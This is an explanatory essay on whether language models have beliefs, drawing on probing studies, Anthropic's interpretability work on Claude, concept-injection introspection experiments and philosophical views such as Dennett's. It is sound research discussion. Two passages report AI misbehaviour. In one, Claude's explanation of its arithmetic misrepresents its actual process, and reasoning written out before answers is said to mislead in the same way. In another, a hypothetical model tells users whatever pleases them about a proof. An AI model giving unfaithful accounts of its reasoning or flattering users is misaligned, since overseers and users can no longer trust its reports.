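In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2024), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark looked for a representation like Othello-GPT's board in ordinary language models. They gave Llama-2 models the names of places, people and works, and trained linear probes to read locations or dates from the models' activity. They reported high scores, but a name's spelling can reveal a lot about the location or date. Garg therefore measured how well short strings of letters in the names predicted the same locations and dates without a language model.

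| What the probe had to predict | R² from spelling alone | R² from Llama-2 with 7 billion weights | R² from Llama-2 with 70 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of places worldwide | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Location of US places | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Location of New York City places | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Dates of historical figures | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Dates of songs, films and books | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
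| Dates of news headlines | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.75 |

The models clearly contain information about where places are in the world and in the United States that the places' names alone don't reveal. There is no good evidence that they contain a map of New York City, because place names there often include a borough or street number, and the models predicted locations about as well as the spelling of the names did.

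Showing that a model uses these maps is harder. Williams describes an experiment in which Yida Chen and colleagues shifted two older models' activity away from the values that a probe associated with a city's true location. The models then became much worse at naming the city's country. Shifting the activity towards the true location helped only slightly. This suggests that the models used the information, but Williams points out that Chen and colleagues didn't compare the map with the alternative, the statistics of which place names appear together in text.

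Williams proposes altering a model's activity to match either the world or the text more closely, and seeing which change improves its performance more. The test needs cases where the world and the text differ. For example, people may mention Australia with Sydney more often than with Canberra, the capital. The altered Othello boards provided a similar contrast because they went beyond anything in the move lists, but the rules of Othello determined which moves were legal on them. For a language model, the result would also depend on whether success means predicting text or getting the facts right.

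## Claude and other deployed models: whether a language model has beliefs

Othello-GPT has states that encode the colour of every disc, and it uses them to predict moves. But it sounds like an exaggeration to say that it *believes* there is a black disc on C4. To believe something is to take it to be true and rely on it in reasoning and acting. A road atlas contains the information that Dallas is in Texas, but it doesn't take anything to be true. A language model can also process a claim without accepting it, for example when a user asks it to summarise a flat-earth pamphlet. To show that a model has beliefs, researchers need to find out what it does with its information.

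Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has looked for such evidence inside models that the public uses.

### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Claude model from October 2024. The model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might get from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to its capital, or it might have stored a direct link between "Dallas", "capital" and "Austin".

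Single neurons in a language model often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers trained a more readable network to imitate part of Claude. Only a few of this network's 30 million units, called *features*, are active at once. The researchers labelled the features by reading the texts that activated them, then traced how they affected one another. When the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with features for naming a capital to favour "Austin". The "Dallas" features also favoured "Austin" directly, without going through the "Texas" features.

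This chain described the imitation, so the researchers then tested it in Claude itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. They also ran a matching sentence about Oakland to find the features for California. When they suppressed the Texas features in the original sentence and switched on the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

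This is good evidence that the model goes through a state that carries information about Texas. It is less clear that the model believes Dallas is in Texas. The feature corresponds to a place, and a place can't be true or false. If the model stores the claim about Dallas anywhere, it is presumably in the connections from one group of features to the other. That doesn't rule out belief, since most of a person's beliefs are also stored but inactive at any given moment.

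Another of their examples looks more like belief. The researchers described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, a headache and abdominal pain, and asked the model which other symptom a doctor should check for. They didn't mention pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, but features for it became active, along with features for gallbladder and bile-duct disorders. The model suggested asking about disturbed vision, a sign of pre-eclampsia. When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, it suggested asking about loss of appetite, which fits a gallbladder or bile-duct disorder. The model seems to have had a leading hypothesis and a rival one, and its advice depended on which was stronger.

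Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small part of what the model was doing. The examples therefore show that Claude can work in this way, but not how often it does.

### The model's account of its own arithmetic

The same researchers examined how Claude adds 36 and 59 and found two processes running in parallel. One estimated that the sum was near 92. The other worked out only the last digit, using what amounts to a memorised table in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Combining the two results gives 95.

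When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the method children learn at school: adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. They found no sign of that method, even when they traced the longer conversation that included the question. In their view, the model learned to add and to explain addition in different ways. Training shaped whatever internal process gave right answers, while the explanations came from imitating people's.

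The mismatch is a reason not to trust the model's description of itself, but it isn't evidence that the model lacks beliefs about sums, because people make similar mistakes. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people often invent plausible reasons for their own behaviour without realising it. As Lindsey and colleagues note, the reasoning a model writes out before answering often misrepresents its internal process too, so it is weak evidence of mental content.

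### Whether models notice a planted concept

A fairer test of self-knowledge would ask a model about an inner state that the researcher has put into it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) reports experiments of this kind that Anthropic ran on Claude models in 2025. To get a vector for "bread", Lindsey recorded a model's activity after the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activity after the same request about other words. He then told the model that he could inject "thoughts" into its mind and asked whether it detected one. On some trials, he added the bread vector to the model's activity while it answered.

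A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept correctly. Otherwise, the model could have inferred the injection from its own text, for example from repeated mentions of bread. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time with the best injection strength, applied about two thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials without an injection, the publicly available models never reported one.

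An injection might make a model more likely to say yes to any question. Lindsey therefore injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions to which the answer was no, and the models didn't say yes any more often. The injection might also make a model more likely to talk about the injected concept, such as bread, and to report an "injected thought" only as a way to bring it up. To test this, he invited the model to talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing. It still reported the injected concept in 18% of 50 trials.

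In another experiment, Lindsey inserted "bread" as the model's answer where the word was out of place, then asked the model whether it had meant to say that. The model usually called it an accident. If he had also injected the bread vector into the model's activity before the answer, the model was more likely to say that it had meant the word, and it made up a reason for having thought of bread. Injecting the vector after the answer had no such effect. The model's answer about its intention therefore depended partly on its earlier internal activity, even though the text of the conversation was the same.

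Other researchers have found the basic effect in models whose weights are public. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Qwen reported an injection in up to 54% of coherent answers and Llama in up to 32%, depending on where the injection was made, with no false alarms. Neither model named the correct concept more than 14% of the time. Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple" in about three quarters of cases, whatever the real concept was. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something is odd without being able to identify it.

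Their controls also give some reason for caution. Under the same kind of injection, Qwen sometimes agreed that it could feel itself having hands, and in 16% of coherent answers it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. These rates were lower than the rate at which it reported injections into itself, at least in the layers that Lederman and Mahowald relied on. *Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) reports a more negative result, in which a general shift towards "yes" explained all of the models' apparent success.

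*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines how Gemma 3, a model with 27 billion weights, detects injections. Macar and colleagues found features that respond to many kinds of injection and suppress other features that normally make the model answer "no". Before its later training on feedback, Gemma claimed to detect an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. A second model, OLMo, could tell the two cases apart only after training on pairs of better and worse answers. This later training may also hide some of what a model can detect. Removing the pattern of activity that leads Gemma to refuse requests raised its detection rate from 11% to 64%, but also raised its false alarm rate from zero to 7%.

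None of this shows that the models were monitoring their own states. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that in Lindsey's test, "someone has altered my activity" and "something here is unusual" are true on the same trials. They added trials in which they left the model's activity alone but wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some concept. Two open models that had passed Lindsey's test, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, often classed these trials as injections. When the models were also given the option to report a manipulated prompt, Llama did about as well as chance, and Qwen mostly answered that nobody had intervened.

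Singh and colleagues couldn't run this test on Claude, because outsiders have no access to its internal activity. Lindsey had found that Claude models could copy out a sentence correctly while also naming a concept he had injected as they read it. This suggests they don't simply mistake injected concepts for text. But he asked about the sentence and the injected concept in separate questions, and answering those is easier than working out which of the two made a trial unusual.

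A model may also need very little access to its own workings to detect an injection. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo 3, a model with 32 billion weights, nine sentences and disturbed its activity during one of them. When the model's weights were random, a linear probe that read the activity at the end of the prompt identified the right sentence 37% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Early in training, the probe was right 98% of the time, while the model's own answers were no better than chance. By the end of its basic training, the model answered correctly 90% of the time. The disturbance evidently leaves a trace that is easy to read, so a model that learns to report it need not have wider access to its own workings.

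A dog can believe there is food in its bowl without being able to report any of its beliefs. A model with poor introspection could therefore still have beliefs, but its statements about what it believes are weak evidence either way.

### What belief requires beyond a stored fact

An economist can find out whether someone thinks rain is more likely than snow by offering them a choice between a dollar if it rains and a dollar if it snows. This doesn't work on a language model, which can't spend the dollar and may not care about it. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) suggests looking inside the model for a state that marks claims as true or false. It proposes four standards for deciding whether such a state is like a belief, and a state can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree.

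| Standard | What the state has to do |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Mark most claims correctly on subjects the model should know about |
| Coherence | Give the same verdict when someone rephrases a claim, the opposite verdict on its negation, and sensible verdicts on combinations of claims |
| Uniformity | Work in the same way for different subjects, such as cities and numbers |
| Use | Affect what the model writes, in the way a belief should |

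Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy, even though people have false beliefs, because beliefs are supposed to help explain a model's success and could hardly do so if most of them were false. Similarly, someone trying to understand a speaker of an unknown language has to start by assuming that the speaker is right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining.

A probe can be accurate without detecting truth. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes to tell true sentences from false ones using a model's internal activity, with over 80% accuracy on common facts. Their sentences included "Paris is the capital of France" but no negations such as "Paris is not the capital of France". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negations in earlier work, accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. The probes had plainly detected something other than truth that correlated with it in the original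 sentences.

Researchers can test a model's coherence without knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent model shouldn't mark both "it is even" and "it is odd" as true. But coherence is too weak a test on its own, because other properties are just as coherent as truth. A state that marked whatever most people in the West believe would pass many of the same tests.

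The Anthropic studies bear on these standards, though they weren't designed to test them. The clearest evidence concerns use. Replacing Texas with California changed the model's answer the way a change of belief about Dallas would, and suppressing pre-eclampsia changed its medical advice. The studies also provide some evidence of coherence. Lindsey and colleagues found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku completed equivalent prompts in different languages, the main step used the same features each time. These features seem to depend on a sentence's meaning rather than its wording.

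One of the arithmetic features illustrates uniformity. The feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 was also active when the model predicted the year in a reference to volume 36 of a scientific journal, although no one had asked it to add anything. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 came out in 1995, and the model had to add 36 to 1959. When the researchers swapped in the feature for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

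All this evidence is about particular concepts and operations, whereas Herrmann and Levinstein were looking for a mark of truth that applies to any claim. They cite 2023 work by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, which found that the direction in a model's activity that separated true from false could differ even between positive and negative sentences about cities. This counts against uniformity in the models of the time, but models have improved so much since then that it is weak evidence about current ones.

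It is also doubtful that belief requires uniformity. Nobody has shown that human brains mark every belief as true in the same way, and people would still have beliefs if their brains didn't. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that a model might track truth in a piecemeal way and would then have beliefs in some sense. They require uniformity mainly because it would let researchers find out what a model believes about new subjects. That is a good reason to want models to be uniform, but it is no reason to conclude that other models lack beliefs.

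Current models answer accurately across a huge range of subjects and have even proved new theorems. But the accuracy standard applies to an inner state, not to the answers. Something inside the models must track a great deal of truth for them to succeed so often, though it could be many separate states rather than one.

### Knowing the definition but not the concept

Some failures are hard to reconcile with the idea that a model has coherent beliefs. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. It then filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme and, when asked, said that the word didn't rhyme. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) calls this "potemkin understanding", after the sham villages supposedly built to impress visitors.

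"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94% of the time. The paper then tested whether they could use the concepts they had defined correctly. They failed about 40% of the time when asked to produce their own example of a concept, or to edit an example so that it did or didn't fit. When asked whether an example fitted, they were wrong in somewhat over a quarter of cases, compared with half for guessing.

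They argue that an exam can test people's understanding with only a few questions because people misunderstand things in predictable ways. Someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will get the definition wrong and also write bad haikus. A correct definition is therefore good evidence that a person can use the concept, but it is much weaker evidence about a model if models go wrong in ways that people don't.

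The contrast with people is probably too sharp. Many economics students can recite the definition of a dominant strategy but can't find one in an unfamiliar game. Models may rhyme poorly because they receive tokens instead of sounds, though this wouldn't explain errors in game theory. GPT-4o's ability to recognise its own mistake as soon as someone asked about it seems less human. A careless person might do that occasionally, but Mancoridis and colleagues found inconsistency of some kind in every model they tested.

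All seven models date from early 2025 or before. Current models apply technical concepts well enough to write and repair large programs, so we shouldn't assume they fail at the same rates. But the argument about exams doesn't depend on these rates. A model's right answer to a question designed for people is evidence of understanding only if the model's possible misunderstandings resemble people's.

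These results suggest that some of the older models had no single state that they used both to define a concept and to apply it. The models could still have had states with content. For example, a model that misapplies "dominant strategy" may still represent the players, their choices and their payoffs correctly.

### Interpretationists and sceptics

According to interpretationism, we can decide whether a model has beliefs without looking for a mark of truth inside it. Dennett held that we can predict many systems best by taking the *intentional stance*, which means treating them as if they had beliefs and desires and acted sensibly on them. For example, someone playing against a chess computer can predict its moves better by assuming that it wants to win and has noticed the threat to its queen than by thinking about its circuits. In Dennett's view, a system that we can predict reliably and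 in detail this way really does have beliefs, because having beliefs is nothing more than being predictable in this way.

Language models that work as agents are a good case for this approach. Suppose a model runs a program, gets a message that a file is missing, searches two other folders, finds the file and corrects the program. A programmer watching can predict most of these steps by supposing that the model wants the program to work and now believes that the file is somewhere else. Predicting them from the weights would be hopeless. In 2024, Herrmann and Levinstein doubted that anyone could find stable beliefs in a model from its behaviour alone, partly because models did so little besides produce text, but there is now far more behaviour to study.

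The usual objection to interpretationism is that it attributes beliefs too readily. Block's lookup machine, which is impossible to build, would be just as predictable from the intentional stance even though it only looks up replies. A more practical problem is that the stance works only if a model behaves consistently. If a model tells a user who seems proud of a proof that it is correct, but tells a user who seems doubtful that it is incorrect, no single belief about the proof predicts both answers. A desire to please could explain them, but then the model's answers would no longer reveal what it believes about the proof.

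Cappelen and Dever's Whole Hog Thesis is that ChatGPT has a full set of mental states. They argue from ordinary descriptions of what the model does, such as answering questions and making suggestions, rather than from a theory of belief. Answering a question normally requires knowing the answer, and knowing something requires believing it, so they conclude that the model has beliefs. They think it is a mistake to reject these descriptions because the model is "just" a token predictor, as it would be to reject similar descriptions of a person because a person is "just" a collection of cells.

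*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) discusses Cappelen and Dever's comparison of current models with ELIZA, Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist from the 1960s. The impression that ELIZA understands soon disappears in conversation, whereas with current models it persists. Freire and colleagues object that models can become less accurate in long conversations, and that a lasting impression may still be false. The second objection is stronger, because a more convincing ELIZA would also leave a more lasting impression. It doesn't refute the argument from answering questions. However, a search engine also answers questions in an everyday sense, and few people infer that it knows things. Cappelen and Dever therefore need a richer sense of "answer", and whether models answer in that sense is part of the dispute.

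Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein reached a more cautious conclusion in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* They argued that language models have internal representations on each of the main theories of representation. But beliefs and desires also have to produce stable dispositions to act, and they found the evidence for such dispositions inconclusive. Separating the questions of representation and dispositions still seems right, and the growth of agents has changed the second question more than the first. An agent that keeps working towards a goal for hours provides the kind of evidence that was scarce in 2024, although a user usually sets the goal.

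Sceptics reply that a model which predicts text can't really know anything, since sequence prediction is all it does. Herrmann and Levinstein think this confuses the goal a model is trained for with the means it uses to reach that goal. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, not for having true beliefs, but true beliefs helped them do it. A model trained to predict text could likewise come to keep track of what is true.

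Chalmers proposed in 2025 that researchers should try to read a system's propositional attitudes from its workings. Ideally they would produce what he calls a *thought log*, a running record of what the system believes, wants and considers likely at each moment. In the medical example, the log might record that the system considers pre-eclampsia likely and wants to find a symptom that would confirm it. Most current methods don't achieve this because they find concepts rather than whole propositions. A log that lists "Dallas", "Texas" and "capital" doesn't reveal whether the model takes Dallas to be in Texas, doubts it, or is writing a story in which it isn't. To tell these apart, researchers would have to work out how the model combines concepts into propositions and what attitude it has to each one.

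The proposal is useful whichever theory of belief is correct. An interpretationist can check a thought log against behaviour, and someone who thinks beliefs are inner representations can check it against interventions. The proposal also makes the disagreement more definite. If researchers could produce accurate logs that predicted what models did in new situations, sceptics could no longer say that there was only text prediction, and would have to explain what more was needed for belief. They might answer that the system must be conscious, or that its states must matter to it.

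### Who the believer would be

Anyone keeping a thought log would have to decide whose thoughts it records, and the answer isn't obvious. The Anthropic researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", using a made-up name and leaving out the usual conversation format, and it continued with "Pickleball". When a user asked the same network in a normal conversation which sport Michael Batkin plays, it replied that it could find no record of him. It would be strange to say that the network believes both that he plays pickleball and that it has never heard of him.

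One explanation is that the two texts come from different characters. After its initial training, a network can continue any kind of document in any voice, and later training gives it a default voice, that of a helpful assistant. Lindsey and colleagues found part of the mechanism behind the assistant's caution. The format of a conversation activates features for "can't answer", and features for familiar names, such as Michael Jordan, switch them off. When the researchers activated the features for a known answer, the assistant confidently named a sport for Michael Batkin too.

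If the believer is the character, then a network may have many believers, as in the virtual mind reply to Searle. But characters are a poor place to look for beliefs, because a novelist's characters have beliefs only in the story. Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds made this point in 2023 with the game of twenty questions. A model says that it has thought of an object and answers the user's questions about it. If the user then has the program generate the final answer several times, the model may name a different object each time, all of them consistent with its earlier replies. The character has supposedly been thinking of one object throughout, but nothing in the system had settled on one. (A model that can write private notes before it replies could choose an object and write it down.)

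Role-play is only a partial explanation, though. To play a doctor well, a network has to use a lot of information about diseases, and the pre-eclampsia features affect its advice whoever is supposed to be speaking. If the user asks for a scene with an incompetent doctor, the network can use the same information to choose a wrong diagnosis. The character then believes the wrong diagnosis, while the state that guides the writing fits the correct one. That state is a better candidate for a belief than anything the character says.

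The network is a better candidate than the character for having general knowledge. Its weights are the same in every conversation, so if they store the location of Dallas, they store it for every user. But many of a model's apparent beliefs exist only in one conversation. If one user writes that their meeting is on Tuesday and another writes that theirs is on Thursday, the network may process both conversations at once. It doesn't have a confused belief about when the meeting is, because each conversation has its own pattern of activity, which depends on its text.

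This suggests that the believer, if there is one, is the network as it runs on a particular conversation, because only then are the two kinds of information combined. To advise a user whose meeting is on Tuesday in Dallas, the model has to use both what the user wrote and what training left in the weights. This would be an unfamiliar sort of believer, one that starts with broad knowledge, acquires a few beliefs about one person's week, and loses them when the conversation ends. If the program saves notes to a file and a later conversation loads them, some of those beliefs continue, and it is unclear whether there is still one believer or a second one that has read the first one's notes.
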